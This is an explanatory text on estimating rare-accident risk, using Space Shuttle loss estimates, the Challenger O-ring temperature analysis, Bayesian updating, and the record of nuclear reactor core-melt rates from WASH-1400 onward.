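In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman reported to the commission on the Challenger accident that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman noted that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

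Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett list the formal studies in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. The table adds the number of losses each estimate implies for 135 flights; the actual number was two.

| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew on one flight | Basis | Expected losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 | Judgment | 0.001 |
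| Engineers, before Challenger | about 1 in 100 | Judgment | 1.4 |
| Wiggins, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgment | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Weatherwax, 1983 | about 1 in 35 | More use of failure data | 3.9 |
| NASA, 1995 | 1 in 131 | Engines, boosters and three other systems | 1.0 |
| NASA, 1998 | 1 in 234 | Similar, but with the parts analyzed separately | 0.6 |
| NASA, 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Model of the whole Shuttle | 1.5 to 2.2 |

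Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) explain in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* why some early estimates were so low. During the Apollo programme, analysts combined pessimistic guesses about each part of the spacecraft, and the results were so alarming that NASA turned away from probabilities. When NASA later paid for small studies of the Shuttle, it told the analysts to treat its own experts' opinions as data. Those experts put the chance of a solid rocket booster failing at 1 in 100,000 per flight, without any formal analysis.

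The flight record of solid-fuel rockets provided much better evidence. According to Feynman, the safety officer at the launch range had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. Some of those were early failures that engineers had since learned to prevent, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for a mature rocket, and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care. Each Shuttle had two boosters, so its risk of a booster failure was about double the rate for a single rocket. NASA officials replied that the record came from unmanned rockets, and that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

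The Shuttle programme lost two of its 135 flights, an average of 1 in 67.5, but the early flights were probably far more dangerous than that. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's last risk model and 30 years of experience to estimate the risk at earlier points. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes a newspaper's account of the results, which put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 on the next 16 and 1 in 90 by the end.

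Orr (2015), who cites Hamlin's paper directly, gives 1 in 12 for the first flight. The ejection seats probably explain the difference. NASA kept them working only for the first four flights, and the paper's accident scenarios for the first flight include the chance that the seats fail to save the crew. A chart of Hamlin's results also shows the risk changing at the fifth flight. So the risk was probably 1 in 12 while the crew could eject and about 1 in 9 on flights five to nine, and the newspaper probably applied the higher figure to all nine.

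These figures come from a model, so they could be too high. By the newspaper's figures, NASA should have expected to lose 2.6 Shuttles in the first 25 flights, but it lost one. The chance of losing no more than one was about 25 percent, so the record doesn't confirm the estimate or give much reason to reject it.

### Updating between two rival risk levels

Suppose a manager in 1981 gives a 99 percent probability to the figure of 1 in 100,000 and a 1 percent probability to the engineers' figure of 1 in 100. The manager is like Paul, who thought his dam was probably sound but possibly flawed. The forecast for the first flight is the weighted average of the two figures, about 1 in 9,100, and more than 90 percent of it comes from the 1 percent chance that the engineers are right.

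Each safe flight slightly favours the lower risk. A Shuttle with a risk of 1 in 100 comes back safely 99 percent of the time, and one with a risk of 1 in 100,000 almost always does, so one safe flight lowers the odds on the engineers' figure by only 1 percent. After 24 safe flights, its probability is still 0.79 percent. A loss is 1,000 times as likely on the engineers' figure as on the managers', so after the 25th flight Bayes' rule gives

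P(1 in 100 | loss) = (0.0079 × 0.01) / (0.0079 × 0.01 + 0.9921 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.89

The next table continues the calculation to Columbia, on the assumption that the risk never changed.

| After | Probability that the risk is 1 in 100 | Forecast for the next flight |
|---|---|---|
| No flights | 1% | 1 in 9,100 |
| 24 safe flights | 0.79% | 1 in 11,300 |
| The loss of Challenger | 89% | 1 in 113 |
| 87 more safe flights | 77% | 1 in 130 |
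| The loss of Columbia | 99.97% | 1 in 100 |

Cancelling the effect of one loss would take about 690 safe flights, five times as many as the Shuttle ever made. The unexpected loss also made the manager less certain of the rate, as happened after the first flood at Clara's levee.

The initial 1 percent affects the result less than one might expect. A manager who began with 10 percent would reach 99 percent after Challenger, and one who began with 0.1 percent would reach 44 percent, which still gives a forecast of about 1 in 230.

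A manager who considers only risks close to 1 in 100,000 learns almost nothing from a loss. Such a manager might start with a Beta(10, 999,990) prior, which is equivalent to having seen ten losses in a million flights and has a 90 percent range of about 1 in 184,000 to 1 in 64,000. After 24 safe flights and a loss, the forecast rises only from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 91,000. Under this prior, the chance of losing a Shuttle in the first 25 flights was 1 in 4,000, so a sensible person would take the accident as a sign that the prior was wrong. But Bayes' rule can't move probability to a risk that the prior has practically excluded. The first manager could not have reached 1 in 10 either, because that manager's prior gave zero probability to any risk above 1 in 100.

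After the accident, the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* proposed that NASA imagine many thousands of future launches and draw a curve of its beliefs about the fraction that would end in a loss. The horizontal axis would be logarithmic, so that 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 could both appear. The width of the curve would help managers judge whether they needed better hardware or only more tests.

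### The O-rings and the cold

So far, each flight has counted only as safe or not safe. But the boosters came back too, and engineers could examine them.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to the seals in a joint of the right-hand booster. Each Shuttle had six of these "field joints", where crews at the launch site connected the booster segments. Two rubber O-rings in each joint, a primary and a backup, were supposed to keep hot gas from leaking out. On some earlier flights, gas had eroded the primary ring or blown past it.

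Feynman objected to how NASA had reasoned about this damage. On one flight, a ring had eroded to a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". But the designers had intended no erosion, and nobody understood why it was worse on some flights than on others. Feynman compared relying on past successes to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

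Cold makes rubber stiffer and slower to seal. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* lists the joint temperature on every flight. It ranged from 53 to 81°F (12 to 27°C) on the first 24 flights and was 31°F (−1°C) on Challenger's last, 22 degrees Fahrenheit below the previous minimum. NASA recovered the boosters from 23 of the first 24 flights. All four flights colder than 65°F had heat damage or leaks in the field joints, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage or leaks would be 0.4 percent (35 in 8,855).

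Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued with NASA about the cold in a three-hour teleconference the night before the launch. One of them, Allan McDonald, later told the Presidential Commission that NASA had found the temperature data inconclusive because the second-worst leak had happened on one of the warmest launches. The University of Waterloo uses the episode to teach students not to judge a trend from part of the data. The seven damaged flights alone, at temperatures from 53 to 75°F, show no clear pattern. A clear pattern appears only when the 16 undamaged flights, all at 66°F or warmer, are included.

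In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the 23 flights to work out what NASA could have known about the risk that night. They fitted a logistic regression, a curve that relates the probability of damage to temperature, and combined it with the probabilities of the later steps towards disaster. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, and that waiting until the joints had warmed to 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 percent.

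The National Academies' chapter works through a similar calculation as an illustration. For the leak-test pressure that NASA was then using, its curve is

log-odds of erosion in one joint = 8.3 − 0.17 × temperature in °F

This gives a 3 percent chance of erosion in a joint at 70°F, 33 percent at 53°F and 95 percent at 31°F. On earlier flights, gas had blown past about 29 percent of the eroded primary rings, and in about 29 percent of those cases it had also damaged the backup. Multiplying the 31°F erosion probability by these two rates gives a 7.9 percent chance per joint of a damaged backup ring at that temperature.

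The last step is the chance that a damaged backup ring would fail, and nobody had ever seen that happen. Only two backup rings had shown damage, and both had held. In 1985 a Thiokol engineer called the outcome a "jump ball" if the same thing happened in a field joint. If the chance is one in four, which is also what a forecaster would estimate after two successes by starting with all probabilities equally likely, then the chance of losing the Shuttle through at least one of the six joints is

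1 − (1 − 0.079 × 0.25)⁶ ≈ 11 percent

The 90 percent range is 1 to 12 percent, and it would be much wider if it included uncertainty about the one-in-four figure.

Both analyses extend a curve far beyond the data. At 31°F, the 90 percent range for the probability of erosion in a joint runs from 50 to 100 percent, so even the first step, estimating erosion, is quite uncertain. The chapter's table also includes ground test firings at 40, 45 and 49°F, none of which damaged the O-rings. According to the curve, a booster fired at 40°F would have only about a 1 percent chance of avoiding erosion in all three of its field joints. Either the curve is too steep or the test motors differed from those that flew. The 13 percent figure is therefore rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 to justify the managers' confidence.

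### When more of the same data cannot help

Collecting more data is the usual advice for reducing epistemic uncertainty, but it may not help much if the data come from different conditions. If NASA had flown another 1,000 times in warm weather, it would have learned the risk of a warm launch quite precisely, but perhaps very little about the risk of a launch at freezing point. Young gives a mathematical example in which it is exactly true that data from one condition provide very little information about another.

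The example has two regions, which can stand for warm and cold weather. A fair coin is tossed once and hidden. Every result in the cold region is 1 if it landed heads and 0 if it landed tails. In the warm region, each result comes from a separate fair toss. A forecaster has only warm data and has to predict the next cold result.

The proof takes three steps. First, any series of warm results is equally likely whether the hidden coin shows heads or tails, so Bayes' rule leaves its probability at one half however many results come in. Second, the cold result is the same as the hidden coin, so the forecaster's uncertainty about it also stays at one bit. All of that uncertainty is epistemic, because anyone who saw the coin could predict the result with certainty. In the notation of mutual information,

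I(coin; cold result | any amount of warm data) = 1 bit

Third, a single trial in the cold region reveals the coin, and the uncertainty falls to zero.

The conclusion still holds if the results are somewhat noisy. If cold results match the coin only 90 percent of the time, the epistemic part starts at 0.53 bits, and warm data still never reduce it. Ten cold trials reduce it to less than 0.01 bits on average. If only a small fraction of the trials are cold, the total number of trials needed grows in inverse proportion to that fraction. If one launch in 50 took place near freezing, a series of 24 launches would have a 62 percent chance of including no such launch.

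Young also shows that more data from familiar conditions can increase epistemic uncertainty about unfamiliar ones. In another example, two hypotheses agree about one region and disagree about a second. As the number of observations from the first region grows from 2 to 32, the epistemic part of a forecast for the second rises from 0.017 to 0.021 bits on average. The forecaster learns more about what each hypothesis predicts, but not which one is right.

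Young concludes that epistemic uncertainty needs dividing again, into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere would. Machine-learning researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information often also define it as whatever enough data would remove. The hidden coin shows that the measure and the definition can't both be right if "data" means more of the same. Young points out that many systems apply the definition literally, responding to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more samples from the usual source. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition is safer because it doesn't specify where the data must come from.

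The Shuttle was a less extreme case because damage increased as the temperature fell, so flights at 53 and 57°F were some evidence about a launch at 31°F. But they could not show how a damaged backup ring would behave near freezing, and the crew died on the first flight launched in those conditions. The ground firings show that data from new conditions help only if the equipment works in the same way.

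### Risk that changes because people learn

The calculation with two risk levels assumed a fixed risk, but NASA stopped flying after each accident until it had made changes. An accident raised the forecast risk because it was evidence that past flights had been more dangerous than people thought, but it also led to repairs that made future flights safer.

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps, although engineers often assume that a new system becomes steadily more reliable with each use. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main dangers, and it dropped significantly only after events such as the two accidents revealed them. By the end, it was almost ten times lower than at the start.

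Benjamin and colleagues give figures for the main changes in risk. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 percent, from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 17. Smaller improvements followed. In 1998, NASA had to stop using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank. Unexpectedly, more debris began to hit the Shuttle during launch, and the risk rose by about 80 percent. A piece of foam from the tank later broke open Columbia's wing. The changes after that accident cut the risk by about 35 percent. A forecaster who simply counted safe flights would have lowered the risk estimate after each one between 1998 and 2003, even though the risk was higher than before.

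An accident can also reveal dangers besides the one that caused it. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues report in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* that after the Columbia accident, engineers reassessed how much damage the wing's front panels could take. The new findings would have about doubled the estimated risk from tiny meteoroids and orbital debris if NASA had not also introduced inspections in orbit and plans to repair the Shuttle or rescue the crew. The estimated risk from launch debris fell from 1 in 250 to 1 in 840. Half of that reduction came from less foam coming off, and half from the inspections and the repair and rescue plans.

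Their estimate for the whole flight was 1 in 85, with a 90 percent range of 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. They thought it agreed well with the record at the time, two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 1 in 85 describes the Shuttle as it was in 2009, while the record includes the much more dangerous early flights. If Hamlin's later figures for the first 25 flights are right, the expected number of losses in those flights alone was more than two, so the agreement is partly luck.

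Other rockets have also been riskier in their early flights. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, note that new launchers have failed much more often in their first flights than risk assessments predicted. The assessments typically describe a mature rocket, after engineers have removed many faults. For 19 launch systems, Benjamin and colleagues found that about 28 percent of the first few launches failed, compared with 7 percent over the long run.

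In their 2014 version of the analysis, Benjamin and colleagues fitted curves to the Shuttle and three other families of launcher, and found that the risk typically halved after about 40 flights. They attribute this to the policy of fixing each hidden fault as soon as it appears. The curve therefore smooths out a series of failures and repairs, and a programme that flew 40 times without fixing its faults could not expect its risk to halve. The American Delta rocket began with almost no hidden risk, because its designers had replaced the parts that had proved unreliable in an earlier rocket, the Thor.

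Feynman used the Shuttle's main engines to estimate the risk from undiscovered faults. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so this came to a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting known but unfixed faults. NASA's managers claimed that the risk from all causes together was 1 in 100,000.

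### Whether the high estimates are only hindsight

John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme in its last years, said of the early risk that "there was no way to know at the time". Hamlin also grants that it is easy to look back after 30 years and point to risks that are now obvious. If they are right, it is unfair to compare the old estimates with 1 in 10.

Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure how much of the risk only the accidents revealed. They lowered the probabilities of two scenarios in Hamlin's model, booster failure and debris strikes during launch, to the values that analysts gave them by the end of the programme. The result is meant to show what a detailed analysis would have found if neither accident had happened. For the first flight, the risk is 1 in 42 instead of 1 in 12. By the 25th flight, the true risk was about five times what such an analysis would have found,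 which implies an estimate of roughly 1 in 50.

On these figures, the risk was about 1 in 10, so the managers' 1 in 100,000 was too low by a factor of 10,000. A careful study using the knowledge of the time could have raised the estimate to about 1 in 50, and only the last factor of five needed hindsight. Even some of that factor may have been avoidable. The low value for booster failure, about 1 in 1,500, is for the redesigned booster, and anyone who had looked at the history of solid rockets in 1985 would have chosen a much higher one. Weatherwax's 1983 estimate of 1 in 35 was already closer to 1 in 10 than 1 in 50 is, and it implied a slightly better than even chance of losing a Shuttle within 25 flights.

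Benjamin and colleagues call the causes of the Challenger and Columbia accidents underappreciated rather than unknown. Engineers knew before the accidents that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the Shuttle, but they underestimated how likely either was to cause a disaster. One reason was overconfidence after earlier successes. The Presidential Commission on the Challenger accident found that early tests had pointed to a serious flaw in the booster joint, and that NASA and Thiokol ended up treating it as an acceptable risk. It also found that on the eve of the launch, Thiokol first advised in writing against launching below 53°F. Thiokol's managers then reversed that advice while its engineers continued to object, and the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or the engineers' objections.

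The O-ring analyses also benefit from hindsight in a subtler way. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used only data from before the accident, but they knew which part had failed. A statistician in 1985 would have had thousands of other parts to consider, and some of them would have shown alarming patterns by chance. The objection is weaker because Thiokol's engineers had raised the issue of temperature the night before the launch. Paté-Cornell and Dillon also cite work by Kaplan, who showed that a Bayesian analysis of the Shuttle's near misses before 1986 could have indicated a much higher risk.

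The warning before Columbia was less exact. Paté-Cornell's *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* describes a study of the Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles that she and her student Paul Fischbeck based on the first 33 flights and published from 1990 onwards. They estimated that the tiles accounted for about 10 percent of the risk of losing a Shuttle, and that 15 percent of the tiles accounted for 85 percent of that risk. One of the two tiles lost by then had come off after debris hit it, probably insulation from the external tank. They noted that separate NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles. The insulating foam that fatally damaged Columbia hit a carbon panel on the front of the wing, not a tile, so the study had identified the source of the danger but not the part that would fail. NASA's lowest formal risk estimate after Challenger, 1 in 234, dates from 1998, the year the change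 to the foam made the Shuttle more dangerous.

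## Reactor accident rates from engineering models and from the record

When engineers first tried to estimate how often a nuclear power reactor's core would melt, they had no relevant meltdowns to count. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts in 1957 and reported a chance of about 1 in a million per reactor-year for a severe accident, while admitting that nobody knew the real figure or ever would. By the 1970s engineers had a better method, probabilistic risk assessment, which came partly from NASA. They calculated the meltdown rate from failures of pumps, valves and power lines, which are common enough to count. Enough cores have melted since then to check the results, though people disagree about which to count.

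### From pumps and valves to a core-melt rate

A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, because the fragments of split uranium atoms keep decaying. If nothing carries the heat away, the fuel melts. Analysts use two kinds of diagram to describe how this could happen. An event tree starts with a problem, such as a power cut, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and traces back the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Failure rates for the parts give the probability that the system fails, and multiplying the probabilities along a branch of the event tree gives the rate of that accident.

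The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, works through an accident that begins when a plant loses its outside power supply. This happens about 0.2 times per reactor-year. The backup cooling system then fails 1.5 times in 10,000, and in one case out of five nobody restores the power within about an hour, which is too late. So the rate is

0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 per year

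This sequence makes up about an eighth of the study's total. The power cut that makes the backup system necessary also makes it less reliable, because some of its pumps are electric. The middle number in the multiplication must therefore be the system's chance of failing without outside power. With outside power, it would fail only 0.4 times in 10,000.

Uncertainty about the inputs makes the calculated rate uncertain. Suppose the analysts know each of the three numbers above to within a factor of 3. If the errors are independent and follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the product is uncertain by a factor of 3^√3, or about 7. If the analysts were too optimistic about all three numbers for the same reason, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27. For a whole plant, a computer draws a value for every input from its distribution, calculates the core-melt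 rate, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution over the rate.

### The 1975 estimate and its critics

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the Reactor Safety Study, which took three years and cost about $4 million. It estimated the core-melt rate at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an error band of a factor of 5 either way, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

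Three years later, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis examined the calculation for the Commission. Its *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method but found the error bands "greatly understated". The group could not say whether the rate was too high or too low. The original study gave operators little credit for improvising during an accident, which pushed its estimate up, but it may also have missed some accidents, and it dealt poorly with single causes that disable several systems at once.

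Lewis and colleagues' best example concerns three neighbouring control rods, which have to slide into the core to stop the chain reaction. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects all three, they fail together once in a million attempts. The study had no good way to choose between these figures, so it took the square root of their product, which gives one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The ordinary average would have been 500 times higher.

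The study used the same shortcut for earthquakes. It estimated that an earthquake of the size a plant was built to survive had a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling any one safety system. The chance that such an earthquake would disable two systems together was therefore between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, and the study chose about 1 in 30,000. It judged the risk from tidal waves negligible, because designers of coastal plants had to allow for the largest waves they could expect.

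The group also pointed out that Rasmussen's team had analyzed only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. Lewis said in an interview on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty.

The power industry's research institute, EPRI, thought the estimate was too pessimistic. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's mean rate was most likely 12 times too high, and could be too low by at most a factor of 4. But it agreed that the error bars were too small, by a factor of 13. A short article titled *WASH-1400* (1981) compared the study with operating experience and found that its core-melt probability could not be an underestimate.

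### Probability of frequency

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the two kinds of uncertainty different names, which gave people arguing about error bands a clear way to say how sure they were of a probability. They use "frequency" for the rate at which an accident would occur if a plant ran for millions of years, and "probability" for a person's degree of belief about that frequency. An analyst then reports a probability distribution over the frequency, which they call "probability of frequency". In the terms used here, the frequency describes the aleatory uncertainty and the probability describes the epistemic uncertainty.

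Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. If the frequencies were known, a single curve could show how often accidents of each size or worse would occur. Since they are not, Kaplan and Garrick draw a family of curves. The analyst is 90 percent sure, for example, that the true frequency is no higher than the one shown on the 90 percent curve. Averaging over the family produces a single curve from which the family can't be recovered.

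Kaplan and Garrick also answered critics who feared accidents that nobody had thought of. They add a category called "other" to the list and estimate its frequency with Bayes' theorem, as they would for any category, using as evidence the fact that no such accident has happened yet. The approach is sensible, but that evidence was weak in 1975. The Reactor Safety Study counted almost 2,000 reactor-years, most of them military, without an accident affecting the public. By the 3/n bound, that record rules out only frequencies above 1 in 670 per reactor-year, which is 30 times the study's figure for all core melts. Any further confidence that unlisted accidents were rare had to come from trust in the analysts' thoroughness.

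In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a successor study, NUREG-1150, which analyzed five plants separately. Experience since 1975 had revealed new kinds of failure, such as leaking seals on the main coolant pumps, and more ways for one system to bring down another. It had also revealed new ways for operators to rescue a plant. The effects of these discoveries on the estimated core-damage rate nearly cancelled out. The mean rate for the five plants was 1 in 11,200 per reactor-year, compared with about 1 in 12,400 for the 1975 study. The 1975 study's published figure was just over half the 1990 rate, but it was a median, and for a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 5, the mean is 1.6 times the median. NUREG-1150 also advised caution about any rate below 1 in 100,000, because of what the models might still leave out.

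### What counts as an accident

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, use a list of ten accidents that melted at least part of a core:

| Year | Reactor | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Sodium Reactor Experiment, California | Sodium-cooled |
| 1961 | SL-1, Idaho | Experimental |
| 1966 | Enrico Fermi 1, Michigan | Sodium-cooled breeder |
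| 1967 | Chapelcross 2, Scotland | Gas-cooled |
| 1969 | Saint-Laurent, France | Gas-cooled |
| 1979 | Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania | Pressurized water |
| 1980 | Saint-Laurent, France | Gas-cooled |
| 1986 | Chernobyl 4, Ukraine | Soviet graphite-moderated |
| 1989 | Greifswald 5, East Germany | Pressurized water |
| 2011 | Fukushima Daiichi 1, 2 and 3, Japan | Boiling water |

By 2012 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Another 15 years or so at a little over 400 reactors brings the total to roughly 21,000 by the end of 2026, with no further core melt. The accident rate depends heavily on which accidents and years are counted.

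| What counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | One per |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole list | 10 | 21,000 | 2,100 reactor-years |
| The list, with Fukushima as three | 12 | 21,000 | 1,750 |
| The list without SL-1, which supplied no power to the grid | 9 | 21,000 | 2,300 |
| Major releases of radioactivity (Chernobyl and Fukushima) | 2 | 21,000 | 10,500 |
| US commercial reactors since 1976 | 1 | about 5,000 | 5,000 |
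| All reactors since 1990 | 1 | about 15,500 | 15,500 |

Published figures differ for the same reasons. The book chapter *General Conclusions* counts 11 core melts in 14,400 reactor-years, or one per 1,300. Leaving out SL-1 and counting three melts at Fukushima would give exactly 11.

Fukushima should count as three accidents when estimating the chance that a particular reactor will melt down, because three reactors did. It should count as one when estimating the chance of another accident anywhere, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns and a Poisson process assumes independent events. Treating them as three independent accidents would also make the rate look more certain than it is.

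A wider definition of an accident provides more data. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) analyzed 216 accidents and incidents, twice as many as the best earlier collection. To estimate the rate of core melts from such a list, however, a forecaster must also know what share of the lesser events would lead to a core melt, as with Waymo's injuries and deaths.

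Risk models can help estimate that share. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, if a plant discovers that an emergency pump has been broken for six months, analysts can set that pump's chance of working to zero and calculate how much the core-melt risk rose. After a fire burned through electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, the 1975 study similarly estimated that such fires would add about 20 percent to the core-melt rate. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires added so little risk.

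### Updating the 1975 estimate

The Gamma-Poisson rule used for Clara's levee can update the study's estimate with the record since 1975. Five of the ten accidents and about 20,000 of the 21,000 reactor-years came after 1975.

A Gamma(1.5, 18,000) prior closely matches the study's error band and carries as much weight as observing 1.5 core melts in 18,000 reactor-years. A forecaster who agreed with Lewis that the band was too narrow could use a Gamma(0.5, 6,000) prior, which has the same mean but a third of the weight. The table assumes about 700 reactor-years of operation between the study and Three Mile Island.

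| | Narrow prior | Wide prior |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent range in 1975 | 1 in 102,000 to 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 3 million to 1 in 3,100 |
| Mean in 1975 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Mean after Three Mile Island | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 4,500 |
| Mean at the end of 2026 | 1 in 5,800 | 1 in 4,700 |
| 90 percent range at the end of 2026 | 1 in 12,900 to 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 11,400 to 1 in 2,600 |

Three Mile Island raised the forecast by 60 percent with the narrow prior and by 170 percent with the wide one. By 2026 the choice of prior hardly affects the forecast. Counting Fukushima as three accidents would move the narrow-prior estimate to 1 in 4,500, a slightly bigger change than switching priors would make.

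With the study's own error band, the chance of five or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years was 8 percent. If the rate had been exactly 1 in 20,000, the chance would have been only 0.4 percent. The error band was therefore fairly reasonable, and most of the fault lies with people who quoted the rate without it. EPRI's most likely correction fits the record much less well, because a mean rate 12 times lower implies about 0.14 accidents. EPRI's outer limit, that the study could be too low by a factor of 4, is consistent with the updated mean, which is only 2 to 2.5 times the original.

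This comparison is a little unfair to Rasmussen's team, which studied American water-cooled reactors and never claimed to cover Chernobyl or Saint-Laurent. The American record alone, with one accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, gives a rate of 1 in 9,200 with the narrow prior and 1 in 7,300 with the wide one. But this smaller record is much weaker evidence, because even at a rate of 1 in 20,000 there was a 22 percent chance of at least one melt over those 5,000 reactor-years.

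### Has the rate fallen?

The nuclear industry's main objection to such calculations is that reactors have become safer, so old accidents overstate today's risk. The Reactor Safety Study had already warned against multiplying its rate by the 1,000 reactors that might be running in 2000, because later designs would probably be better.

The record supports a decline in the accident rate. Five of the ten accidents happened by 1969, in roughly the first 500 reactor-years, a rate of one per 100 reactor-years. Many of those reactors were prototypes of designs that few countries still use, but the decline remains without these early accidents. Of the five accidents since 1975, four happened before 1990, in only about a fifth of the reactor-years since 1975. If the rate had been constant, the chance of at least four happening in that period would have been under 1 percent. That figure somewhat exaggerates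 the evidence, because the 1990 cutoff favors this result by falling just after the Greifswald accident. If Fukushima counts as three accidents, the chance is about 3 or 4 percent.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque compared four ways of estimating the rate, each with and without Fukushima, which they count as one accident.

| Model | Rate before Fukushima | Rate after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, record only | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 | 8% |
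| Constant rate, with a prior of one melt in 10,000 reactor-years | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 | 8% |
| Rate that changes steadily over time | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 230% |
| Recent years count more | 1 in 22,600 | 1 in 510 | 4,300% |

In the third model, the rate is

λ = e^(β₀ + β₁ × year)

The fitted value of β₁ is −0.115, so the rate falls by 11 percent a year and halves every six years. This gives a much lower rate, close to those from engineering models. A 2008 EPRI report, for example, put the core-damage rate at American plants at about 1 in 50,000. If the trend had continued, the rate would be about 1 in 175,000 in 2026. But the fitted curve depends heavily on the early accidents, and it assumes that reactors have kept getting safer as fast as they did between 1960 and 1980. Before Fukushima, the model gave only a 0.4 percent chance of a core melt anywhere in the world in 2011.

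The fourth model allows the accident rate to drift over time and gives older evidence less weight. Each year's evidence keeps 81 percent of its weight after one year and 13 percent after ten. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer this model because a statistical test rejected the assumption that accidents in different years are independent. Reactors last for decades, so the same strengths and weaknesses persist from one year to the next.

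They describe the rise after Fukushima as about tenfold, although the two rates they report differ by a factor of 44. They argue that a large rise is realistic because the accident exposed faults that plants in other countries could share. Waves over 10 metres high had struck that coast before. Evidence of them emerged in the 1980s, after the plant was built, but neither the operator nor the regulator, which was too close to the industry, acted on it.

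The argument is good, but the number is not believable. A rate of 1 in 510 per reactor-year implies a 57 percent chance of another core melt among 433 reactors within a year. An accident can reveal a weakness that many plants share, but that does not mean the world's reactors suddenly became 44 times more dangerous. The model gives older data so little weight that one accident outweighs decades of operation.

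The accident rate has almost certainly fallen since the 1960s, but nobody knows whether it is still falling. One event in 15,500 reactor-years since 1990 fits a rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, but it also fits 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000 reasonably well.

Makers of new reactors quote much lower rates. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by WISE International, a group critical of nuclear power, cites the physicist M.V. Ramana's objections to two of them: one core-damage accident in 1.6 million reactor-years for Areva's EPR and one in 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000. New designs may well be safer, but these rates are 16 and 20 times below the level at which NUREG-1150 advised caution, and no operating record could confirm them. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 2 million by the 3/n bound would take 6 million reactor-years without a core-damage accident.

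### One reactor and four hundred

A rate that sounds tiny for one reactor can mean frequent accidents worldwide. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, calculate that 400 reactors would have one accident every 25 years on average at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and one every 2,500 years at 1 in a million. The next table uses 420 reactors and some of the rates above. The last three rows hold the rate fixed.

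| Source of the rate | One reactor, next year | At least one accident among 420 reactors in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Record since 1975, wide prior (1 in 4,700) | 0.02% | 56% |
| EPRI in 2008 (1 in 50,000) | 0.002% | 8% |
| Falling trend, extended to 2026 (1 in 175,000) | 0.0006% | 2.4% |
| Westinghouse's AP1000 (1 in 2 million) | 0.00005% | 0.2% |

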